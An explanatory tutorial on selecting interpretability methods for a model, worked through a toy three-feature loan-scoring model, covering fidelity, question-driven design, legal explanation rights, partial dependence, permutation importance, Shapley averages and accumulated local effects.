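# Choosing an interpretability method for global understanding, single predictions, feature interactions and comparisons between models

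## Post-hoc explanations and the four needs they serve

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a score, a label or the next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the example data. A person can read the numbers in a small model and follow how they produce an output. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because a single prediction may take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning.

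A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of such a function, made after training without changing the model. It can be a ranking of the inputs, a few if-then rules, a curve, or a heat map laid over a picture. The alternative is to train only models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, prefer readable models whenever they predict well enough. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants them to replace post-hoc explanation altogether where the stakes are high, because complicated models are often little more accurate on tables of meaningful data. This objection is serious, and anyone building a new credit model should probably try a simple one first. Post-hoc methods are for models already in use and models that no readable one has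 matched.

### A loan model small enough to check

Explanations of large models are hard to check, because nobody has the right answer to hold them against. A toy model gets round this. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no facts: x1 is 1 for someone with a steady job, x2 is 1 for someone with a long credit history, and x3 is 1 for someone with savings. Each is 0 otherwise. The score is

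f = 2·x1 + 3·ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

and the lender approves a score of 3 or more. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks: it turns negative values into 0 and leaves every other value as it is. The sum inside the brackets is 1 for an applicant with both a long history and savings, 0 for an applicant with only one of them, and −1 for an applicant with neither. ReLU turns that −1 into 0. So the whole term is worth 3 to people who have both and nothing to anyone else, and on these inputs the formula comes to

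f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3

The three facts are independent of one another and each holds for half of all applicants, which makes the eight possible applicants equally common.

| Steady job (x1) | Long credit history (x2) | Savings (x3) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | denied |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | denied |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | denied |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | denied |
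| 1 | 1 | 0 (applicant B) | 2 | denied |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | denied |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (applicant A) | 5 | approved |

Applicant A has the job, the credit history and savings, scores 5 and gets the loan. Applicant B has the job and the credit history but no savings, scores 2 and does not get the loan.

In the table, a steady job adds 2 to an applicant's score but never changes the decision, because the lender approves exactly the people with both a long history and savings. An explanation of the score therefore has to include the job, while an explanation of the decision can leave it out. Both would be correct, so anyone who asks for an explanation has to say which output they mean. The two formulas agree when x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, but they can differ at values in between. At one half each, the ReLU term gives 0 and the product term gives 0.75. No applicant has these values, but some gradient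 methods evaluate the model at such points.

### Four things people ask

The bank's risk manager asks what raises or lowers the score across all applicants. This is the need for global understanding, and the answer describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs.

Applicant B wants to know why the bank turned down their loan application. Answering this takes a per-input explanation, which accounts for the output on one input. An average over the population can't replace it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that input features (the separate parts of an input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word) can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all for one case, or the reverse. For example, savings would have got B the loan but would have done nothing for an applicant with a job and no credit history.

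A financial adviser who asks whether savings help only people with a long credit history is asking about an interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect of features and the sum of their separate effects. In the loan model, a long history and savings each add nothing alone, but together they add 3. Interactions matter just as much in text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. A list of important words may well contain "Rodney", but it cannot show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence, and this match supports the verdict.

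Comparing models means finding out what they do differently, as when the bank's auditor asks what changed after the model was replaced in January. This requires more than comparing accuracy scores. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and the one with higher accuracy on validation data was much worse. Explanations exposed the problem, since one of their classifiers reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts while relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of the dataset that would not carry over to other text.

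### Three levels of access, three families of method

What an analyst can do about any of these questions depends on how much of the model the owner lets them see.

An analyst who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still use perturbation and surrogate methods. Perturbation means changing or removing part of an input and recording how the output changes. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a small tree, that the analyst fits to many input-output pairs from the complex model and then interprets in its place. Perturbation often supplies the data for fitting a surrogate. For example, LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, perturbs one input many times and fits a linear formula to the results. Methods that need only inputs and outputs are model-agnostic, so they can be used on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a set of hand-written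 rules.

Access to gradients allows a different approach. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly, and a neural network can compute these rates for all its input features in one backward pass through its layers. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that gradient methods need one or a few passes, while perturbation needs at least about as many runs of the model as there are input features. The difference is negligible for three loan questions, but it can make perturbation impractical for a photograph of a million pixels. However, Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, needs the model's weights and gradients, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) lists commercial decision services among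 the places where outsiders cannot get them.

Activations are the values that the units inside a network take on a given input. An analyst can read them to look for what a unit responds to, and overwrite them to test how the unit affects the output. The loan model's only hidden unit, the ReLU, has an activation of 1 for applicant A and 0 for applicant B. Activation-based methods study internal components rather than input features, but Zhang and colleagues observe that the same techniques carry over: researchers perturb the components, take gradients with respect to them and fit linear approximations to them.

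AI auditors use slightly different terms for access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as certain activations or output probabilities) and white-box access (everything, including weights, gradients and activations). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, build on this scheme and report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Grey-box access can include activations without gradients, but anyone with a network's weights has access to both.

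Casper and colleagues think that output-only explanations are often unreliable. They say these methods can fail to identify which input features cause an output, and a developer who wants to hide something can rig a model so that its explanations look innocent. Rigging is mainly a concern for outside audits, and less so for a bank's own analyst. Deeper access does not guarantee a better explanation either. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map can show where the relevant pixels are without showing anything about how the network uses them.

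The choice of family is separate from the need. A surrogate can imitate the loan model over all eight applicants, as a global explanation, or only near applicant B, as a per-input one. Averaging per-input scores over many people gives a global summary. Activations can serve all four needs. An analyst can examine what a unit responds to over a whole dataset, which units were active for one input, whether a unit responds only when two input features are present together (as the ReLU in the loan model does), and whether two networks contain similar units. Access to the model rules out some families but does not determine which of the others suits the question.

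### Fidelity, and explanations that are readable and wrong

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does; many papers call it faithfulness. It is distinct from the model's accuracy, since a faithful explanation of a bad model will describe bad behaviour. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measure it by treating the explanation as a small model g that makes predictions of its own. If d(x) is the real model's decision on input x, and the loss ℓ is 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree, then

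fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(g(x), d(x)) over the population

The explanation "the bank approves people who have savings" is short and sounds sensible. It matches the loan model on six of the eight applicants, a fidelity of 0.75, but it is false for the two who have savings and no credit history. Simplifying an explanation usually loses some fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues build this trade-off into LIME, which penalises an explanation both for departing from the model near the chosen input and for being complicated. Rudin is more critical and argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that its reader cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

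Even a high fidelity score does not show that an explanation captures how the model reached its outputs, because the formula compares only the outputs. Suppose that, in another town, everyone with savings also had a long credit history and everyone without savings lacked one. The savings-only explanation would match every decision, with a fidelity of 1, but would still leave out half of what the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases exist and build one. Their classifier for bail decisions used race and gender, but their explanation of it left both out and listed factors that seem more acceptable, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing this explanation than after seeing the classifier itself.

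A surrogate model can also include a feature that the original model does not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. If so, a surrogate that includes race could approximate the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

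Rudin holds that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, since it would then be the model itself, while Lakkaraju and Bastani present explanations that have it. The two claims are compatible because Rudin means agreement with the model's computation, and the formula measures agreement between outputs on the usual population. A useful intermediate test, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The savings-only explanation would fail this test for an applicant with savings and no credit history, even in a town where no such person lives. The reasons a language model gives for an answer are also outputs of the model and need the same kind of checking.

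Murdoch and colleagues use three criteria to judge an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy, or fidelity, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen. A post-hoc method does not change the model, so the analyst can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

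High predictive and descriptive accuracy do not show that an explanation of a model also explains the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that neither comparing predictions with outcomes nor comparing the explanation with the model establishes that the model works as the phenomenon does. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a model designed to be readable. Researchers trained it on 14,199 pneumonia patients and found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated those patients aggressively and the treatment worked. A hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would have put patients with asthma in danger.

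Which explanation is relevant depends on who is asking. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs something quite different from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. The bank's risk manager can use the explanation that a long credit history and savings count only in combination, but Applicant B, who already has the credit history, mostly needs to hear about the savings.

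## How to turn a user's question into a choice of method

An applicant who asks why the bank said no doesn't specify a method, such as a surrogate model or a gradient, so someone else has to work out which one answers the question. This job often falls to designers. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about it. One of them found LIME unsatisfying because it explained why an item was not going to sell, naming "boot cut" as the reason, when she had a what-if question about whether a skinny cut would have done better.

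To guide the interviews, the three researchers listed nine kinds of question that existing techniques and documents could answer. They then used the interviews to expand the list into the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a set of 50 questions that people ask about a model.

### From questions to techniques in four steps

Liao, Pribić and colleagues built a procedure around the question bank in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. They tried it with a team that began work in 2020 on a system for a large hospital. The system's neural network predicted each patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that doctors and nurses could plan care for those most at risk.

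Designers first interview users, asking what questions the AI has to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy, why they would ask each question, and what a good answer would look like. At the hospital, they interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four of whom came through the company rather than the hospital. The nine produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. A team that cannot reach its users can use the question bank as a checklist instead.

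Next, the team groups the questions and decides which groups matter most. The hospital team did this by counting how many clinicians asked each kind of question. All nine asked why a patient had a given risk, six asked how to lower it, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance, mainly for which kinds of patient the predictions might be worse. The team analysed the clinicians' reasons separately, because people can ask the same question for different reasons. A doctor who asks why a patient is at high risk may want to choose a treatment or decide whether to believe the prediction.

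Asking users directly seems worthwhile. The IBM practitioners ranked questions about changing an outcome low and could recall only three examples from their users, yet two thirds of the clinicians asked such a question. The products were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives reason to doubt a designer's guess about what users want.

In the third step, designers and engineers look for techniques that answer the most important groups of questions. Liao and colleagues provide a mapping guide for this. The table lists the guide's nine categories, with the main suggested techniques and a question about the loan model for each.

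| Category | Example from the loan model | Techniques and documents in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Global how | How does the bank score people? | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, rule lists, surrogate trees |
| Why | Why did B score 2? | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | Why didn't B get the loan? | CEM, counterfactual prototypes, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | What would get B the loan? | CEM, DiCE, other counterfactuals |
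| How to still be this | What could change without A losing the loan? | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | What if B lost the job? | Partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects, the What-If Tool |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? | Accuracy measures, uncertainty estimates, model cards |
| Data | Whose records did the bank train on? | Datasheets, FactSheets |
| Output | What should a loan officer do with a score of 2? | FactSheets, model cards |

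SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. CEM (the Contrastive Explanation Method) and DiCE look for changes to the input that would alter the prediction, while Anchors looks for a rule under which the prediction stays the same. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects show how the output changes with one feature, and ProtoDash picks typical examples. People write datasheets, FactSheets and model cards by hand to document a model or its data.

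The guide narrowed the hospital team's options, and the team chose among them partly for convenience. For the why questions, it chose a feature-importance method over LIME and SHAP because the team could reuse code from an earlier project. It chose CEM for questions about lowering the risk, a page of facts for questions about the data, and an uncertainty estimate next to each prediction for questions about performance.

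The last step is to build a prototype and check it against the reasons that users gave. The first prototype showed CEM's raw output, a list of factors that would lower the predicted risk if they changed. Doctors could not change some of these, such as an earlier emergency visit. One clinician had already said in an interview that the suggestions had to be realistic, since "calling everyone born in July" was not an option. The engineers stopped CEM from suggesting features that nobody can change, and the team linked the rest to practical steps, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

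Liao and colleagues leave out the final system and the last round of user research because the details are proprietary. Their case therefore shows that the procedure can catch a bad design early, but not that clinicians made better decisions with the finished system. The team also included several explainability researchers, which most teams probably do not have.

### Questions the guide leaves out

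The guide has no category for comparing two models. The IBM interviews turned up questions about how a system changes, but these fell outside the nine categories, and the guide offers no technique for them. It therefore won't help a bank that has replaced its model find out what the new one does differently.

There is no category for interactions either, though an answer to a "global how" question may happen to reveal one. A surrogate tree that splits first on credit history and then on savings would show that savings count only for people with a long history. A ranking of features by importance would not show this, but it is an equally valid answer under the guide. A team could therefore answer the "global how" question without answering the financial adviser's.

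A longer list of questions is one response to gaps like these. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) offer a bank of 112 questions in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. They want explanations to cover the whole workflow, from the data and the set-up of the analysis to the quality of the model, and to serve domain experts as well as data scientists. But a longer list makes the right question harder to find, and someone still has to match the user's words to it.

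### The selection problem

Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that current interfaces leave the choice of method to people who cannot be expected to match it well to their question.

The first stage concerns what techniques can do. An explanation technique takes a model and an input and returns an explanation, and different techniques answer different questions. A user who wants an explanation of the output y for an input x has a gap in their understanding, φ, which includes their reason for asking. Vlases and Morrison write the user's state as ω = (x, y, φ). Only a subset E\*(ω) of the set of all available techniques, E, can close the gap.

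People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, as a query q, but a conventional interface requires a technique. The next step is therefore to translate q into a chosen technique ê. Either the user does this by picking from a menu, or the developer has already done it by picking a technique in advance.

The final premise is that users cannot be assumed to have this skill. If so, their choices will sometimes miss, and the selection problem occurs whenever

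ê ∉ E\*(ω)

that is, whenever the chosen technique is not one of those that would help. Suppose applicant B wants to know how to get the loan and opens a chart of the features that matter most across all applicants. The chart may be accurate, but it does not tell B what to change.

The argument depends heavily on the final premise, which needs evidence about people. Vlases and Morrison point out that the question bank exists because users can't be expected to classify their own questions, and that researchers who applied the bank found some of its questions hard to tell apart. These points make the premise plausible but don't show how often users choose badly. Vlases and Morrison report no user study, and they ask researchers to test whether users' choices are unreliable.

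The proposed remedy is to put a language model between the user and the techniques. The user types a question, and the language model works out what kind of question it is and calls the technique that fits. In the example design, Gemini 2.5 Flash directs questions about medical images to one of four techniques. Users who already know what they want can choose a technique themselves. Paterakis and colleagues also propose a language-model agent that coordinates techniques and puts their output into plain language.

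A router of this kind removes the menu, but it still chooses a technique from the query alone. Two applicants with the same record as B might both type "Why did you turn me down?" One wants to apply again and needs to hear about savings. The other does have savings, suspects that the bank recorded them wrongly, and needs to see the facts that went into the score. A fixed rule that maps words to techniques would treat both applicants alike and fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before it chooses, though this won't help if it has no suitable technique to call. They also suggest comparing the router with a plain menu of the same techniques, which would be a sensible first test.

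### Recommendations from the model instead of the question

Software can also recommend methods without using the user's question. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that identifies a model's architecture and looks up which methods work with it and with the type of data. For a model that uses a standard image network to answer questions about pictures, the tool suggests nine methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only inputs and outputs. It then tunes each method's settings, by default to make the explanation match the model's behaviour more closely.

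For a tabular model, such as the loan model, the lookup table leaves only LIME and KernelSHAP. The tool seems to cover more in practice, since one of the paper's examples applies Integrated Gradients to hospital records. Applicant B, the auditor and the risk manager would all get the same recommendation. All the listed methods attribute an output to input features, and none of them can produce advice about what to change, however well it is tuned.

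In a survey of 31 developers and researchers, the recommendation feature scored 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction, the highest of the tool's four features. Users need this kind of help, since nearly half of the 27 who had used explanation methods before said that finding and applying them was difficult. However, the participants tried the tool on image classification and rated its convenience and usefulness, so we can't tell from their scores whether its explanations answered anyone's question. An earlier tool, AutoXAI, aimed to fit explanations to tasks and user contexts, but Kim and colleagues note that it did this by using only model-agnostic methods.

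Compatibility with the model is best checked once the question is clear. This rules out methods that cannot run, but several may remain, and they may disagree with one another.

### A specification to fill in first

Starting from the user's role can help clarify the question. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the people whom decisions affect. They recommend counterfactuals for everyone except developers, and surrogates and gradient attributions for developers and validators. But they accept that one person can have several roles, and one role can come with many questions. An auditor, for example, may want to know about both a single complaint and the whole population.

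Specifying the request in detail is safer. Six details largely determine the choice of method: which output to explain, which inputs to cover, what to compare against, which units to use, what action the explanation will inform, and what access to the model is available.

Each of them, including the comparison, can change the answer. For example, B's score of 2 is above the eight applicants' average of 1.75, so measured against the average, B has no low score to explain. But B scores 3 points less than an otherwise identical applicant who has savings.

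| | Applicant B | The bank's auditor | An engineer replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would have got me the loan? | Does a steady job affect who gets a loan? | Who will get a different decision? |
| Output | The decision | The decision | The decision and the score |
| Inputs | B's own three facts | All eight kinds of applicant, varying the job | Everyone the new model will score, including new kinds of applicant |
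| Compared with | The most similar applicant who gets the loan | The same applicants with the job fact switched | The old model's output for the same applicant |
| Units | Facts to change | Percentage points of the approval rate | Changed decisions and points of score |
| Action | Save and apply again, or correct an error | Pass the model or demand changes | Release the new model or hold it back |
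| Access | None, so the bank runs the queries | Queries, plus internals if the bank allows it | Full access to both models |

A counterfactual is the appropriate method for B's column. Adding savings raises B's score from 2 to 5, and it is the only single change to B's facts that would get B the loan.

The auditor needs to switch the job fact for every applicant and count approvals. The lender approves one in four applicants with or without a steady job, so the effect is 0 percentage points. If the auditor had measured the score instead of approvals, the same test would have shown an effect of 2 points, and the auditor might have reported a concern about something that never decides a loan.

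The engineer should run both models on the same applicants and list the disagreements. Suppose the new model uses the product formula, 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, which matches the old model on yes-or-no facts. If the bank starts to grade credit history and savings on a scale from 0 to 1, an applicant with a steady job and 0.6 on both scores 2.6 under the old model, which would deny them, and 3.08 under the new one, which would approve them. A test on the eight original kinds of applicant would miss this difference, so the specification has to cover the inputs that the new model will receive.

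The engineer has access to gradients and activations but doesn't need them for any of these three requests. They would help if the engineer wanted to know which parts of the two networks cause the disagreement.

### When the law sets the question

For decisions about people, the law may set part of the specification. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means.

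The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough, but a complex formula alone is not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

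The ruling suggests giving applicant B a per-input explanation that covers B's own data, and a counterfactual is a natural form for it. The words "actually applied" also make surrogates risky, since even a high-fidelity one may describe a procedure the bank never used.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An attribution cannot cover all of this, because if a loan officer reviews the score before B gets an answer, the explanation has to include what the officer did.

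It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was August 2, 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay may not extend to Article 86, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems. A bank would be prudent to prepare as though the right already applied.

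Legal experts are not convinced that standard explanations meet even the older GDPR duties. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed such experts explanations of a credit model that had rejected a loan applicant. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal consultant, and six gave follow-up interviews. Everyone saw a SHAP plot for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP plot for the applicant, counterfactuals from DiCE, and if-then rules from LORE.

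The experts found the global plot the least useful. It included nothing about the applicant's own case, and they did not think an average customer could use it to contest the decision. When asked to compare, they preferred per-input explanations. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help someone contest a decision, but the experts considered these inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. They were evenly split on whether the applicant's SHAP plot would help with a challenge, and their opinions on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

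In the view of State and colleagues, GDPR compliance depends largely on whether an explanation lets people exercise their rights, such as the right under Article 22 to contest an automated decision. They do not conclude that any of the methods complies. The study had nine participants and one scenario, so its results cannot be used to rank the methods, but the criterion is useful because it ties the explanation to an action.

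Global explanations can still be useful to people who prefer per-input ones. Two of the interviewees wanted both, and one of them wanted the "global before and local afterwards". Many also asked for plain text alongside the plots. In two interviews, experts wanted to know why the decision was lawful as well as how the model reached it. Attributions and counterfactuals can show B that savings affected the decision, but the bank has to explain why it is allowed to consider them.

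## Feature importance and effect curves for the whole model

The risk manager's question is about the score across all applicants. The most common tools for answering it examine one input feature at a time, and *Methods Overview* divides them into two groups. Feature-effect methods draw a curve of how the output changes as the feature changes. Feature-importance methods give each feature a single number, so that an analyst can rank the features. Both take a sample of data, alter it, run the model on the altered rows and aggregate the results. They differ in what they alter and what they aggregate, and on the loan model these differences are enough to change which feature ranks first.

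### Partial dependence and individual curves

To see how savings affect the score, an analyst can give savings to every applicant in the sample, leave their other facts alone and average the scores. The analyst then takes savings away from everyone and averages again. These two averages are the partial dependence of the score on savings. A feature with many values needs the same calculation at each point on a grid. If rᵢ stands for all the other features of applicant i, and the sample has n applicants, the partial dependence at the value v is

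PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

In the loan model, the average score is 2.75 if everyone has a steady job and 0.75 if nobody does, so the curve's slope is 2. For credit history, the averages are 2.5 and 1, so the slope is 1.5. The numbers for savings are the same as for credit history.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the same calculation for one applicant, f(v, rᵢ), without the averaging. When the analyst varies the job, every applicant's line rises by 2. When the analyst varies savings, the line rises by 3 for applicants with a long credit history and stays flat for everyone else. The partial-dependence slope of 1.5 is a correct average, but no applicant gains 1.5 points from savings. The individual lines behind any partial-dependence curve are therefore worth plotting. Lines that are not parallel show that the feature interacts with at least one other feature, but they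 don't identify which one or measure how strong the interaction is.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature stops carrying information. The analyst first computes the model's error on data with known outcomes. The next step is to shuffle one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's value, and to compute the error again without retraining. The rise in error is the feature's importance. Because shuffling is random, the analyst repeats it and averages. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for such measures, write this as

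importance of feature j = average of L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

where y is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference.

The toy lender has no repayment records, so we use the model's own score as y. The error before shuffling is then 0, and the importance is the expected squared change in the score. Shuffling the job column changes its value for half of the applicants and moves each of their scores by 2, or 4 when squared, so the importance of job is 2. Shuffling credit history also changes its value for half of the applicants, but it affects the score only for those with savings. A quarter of all scores move by 3, or 9 when squared, so the importance of credit history is 2.25.

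| Measure | Steady job | Long credit history | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of partial dependence | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Permutation importance for the score | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Share of decisions that change after shuffling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average absolute Shapley value | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The job has the steepest partial-dependence curve but the lowest permutation importance, because permutation importance counts an interaction in full for each feature involved. Of the 2.25 for credit history, 1.125 comes from its average effect and 1.125 from its interaction with savings. The 2.25 for savings includes the same interaction. Permutation importances are therefore not shares of a total. The three add up to 6.5, but giving each applicant a random other person's score produces an expected squared change of only 5.375. Shuffling credit history and savings together gives 3.375, compared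 with 4.5 for the sum of their separate importances. The package by Burk and colleagues can shuffle groups of features in this way.

The same thing happens with real data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained a neural network on 17,333 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared each feature's average effect with its total effect, which includes interactions. The working-day feature ranked fifth of ten by average effect (0.090) but second by both total effect (0.561) and permutation importance. Its total effect is larger because working days have morning and evening rush hours and other days don't. An analyst who looked only at the average effect would have thought working days hardly mattered.

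The choice of output affects feature importance too. The third row of the table shows the results of repeating the shuffling for the lender's decisions, where the job's importance drops to 0.

### Averaging attributions over many inputs

Another common importance score uses Shapley values. A Shapley value, which the section on single predictions explains, is a feature's share of the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. Averaging its absolute value across applicants gives a global ranking of features. The absolute values are necessary because, as Zhu and Apley point out, the plain average is zero for every feature.

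In the loan model this gives 1 for the job and 0.75 each for credit history and savings, so the job again ranks first. Shapley values divide the interaction between the two features instead of counting it twice.

The average hides the direction of the effect and the differences between people. The 0.75 for savings combines 1.125 for applicants with a long credit history and 0.375 for those without one. A feature that moves everyone's score by 1 gets the same average as a feature that moves one score in ten by 10, though a bank may need to investigate the second more urgently. Plotting the individual attributions with their signs shows much of what the average hides.

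Averaged attributions also use only the prediction function, not the true outcomes (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*). A feature can therefore rank first because it drives the model's mistakes.

### Applicants who hardly exist

So far, the three facts have been independent. In reality, people with a long credit history are probably more likely to have savings. Suppose the two facts match for 98% of applicants: 49% have both, 49% have neither, 1% have only a long credit history, and 1% have only savings.

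The partial dependence of the score on credit history stays the same, with a slope of 1.5, because the calculation still gives everyone a long history whether or not they have savings. Half of the applicants it scores now belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population. ICE curves have this problem too, since one end of nearly every line describes a mixed applicant. In a realistic case, the wage study *TWICE* (2026) supplements partial dependence with another method because the usual calculation would include young workers with long tenure.

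The loan formula is known, so its output for these applicants is at least well defined. A trained model has seen few of them, and its output there may be close to arbitrary. Compare three formulas a bank might end up with:

| Formula | Partial-dependence slope for credit history | Permutation importance of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2·x1 + 3·x2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2·x1 + 3·x3 | 0 | 0 |

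Any two of these formulas give the same score to at least 98% of applicants. The explanations describe the formulas correctly, but they differ only because the formulas score the remaining applicants differently.

Zhu and Apley measured how unstable importance scores are when two features are nearly identical. They generated 200 rows in which both features mattered about equally, trained a neural network, and repeated this 100 times with new data. The networks predicted well on inputs like their training data, but in the run where the features' averaged Shapley values differed most, the scores were 0.689 and 0.005. The widest gap for permutation importance was between 0.201 and 0.930.

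More data reduced the variation between runs but did not remove the problem. With 10,000 rows, a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest (the last two combine many decision trees) were about equally accurate. In the neural network, permutation importance ranked the second feature well above the third, at 2.32 against 1.58, which matched the true function. In the random forest, it ranked the second feature below the third, at 1.87 against 2.01. Zhu and Apley attribute this to the forest's poor predictions outside the range of its training data.

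### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these unrealistic inputs by changing a feature only slightly, and only for people who already have about that value. The analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of people. For each person in an interval, the model runs twice, with the feature at the upper end and then at the lower end, and everything else unchanged. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up these averages from left to right:

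ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one containing v, and the inner sum covers the nₖ people in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

ALE only helps with graded features. With yes-or-no facts, there is only one step and every applicant is in it, so the result for credit history is the same 1.5 as before. Suppose instead that the bank grades credit history and savings from 0 to 1, uses the product formula, and finds that each applicant's two grades are nearly equal, with all grades equally common. Partial dependence on credit history is a straight line with a slope of 1.5. The ALE curve follows 1.5·v², which is nearly flat at the bottom and has a slope of almost 3 at the top. That curve describes the actual applicants better, because someone with a poor credit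 history also has little in savings, so a slightly better history adds almost nothing to their score.

The curve adds up the effects of small steps, each measured on different applicants, so its total rise of 1.5 does not show how much a particular applicant would gain by going from 0 to 1. An applicant with a savings grade of 0.1, for example, would gain only 0.3.

The ALE curve also differs from the average score of people with a given credit history. That average rises faster because people with better histories also tend to have more savings, so it includes the effect of savings too. ALE isolates the effect of credit history.

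ALE needs more data than partial dependence because each interval uses only the people in it. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, tested both methods on simulated data with known true curves. One test used 1,250 rows, two features with a correlation of 0.9, and deliberately overfitted boosted trees. They compared curves from all 1,250 rows, which they had also used for training, with curves from a held-out fifth of the data. For one of the correlated features, the variance of partial dependence was 0.226 on the training data and 0.242 on the held-out data. For ALE, it rose from 0.101 to 0.602.

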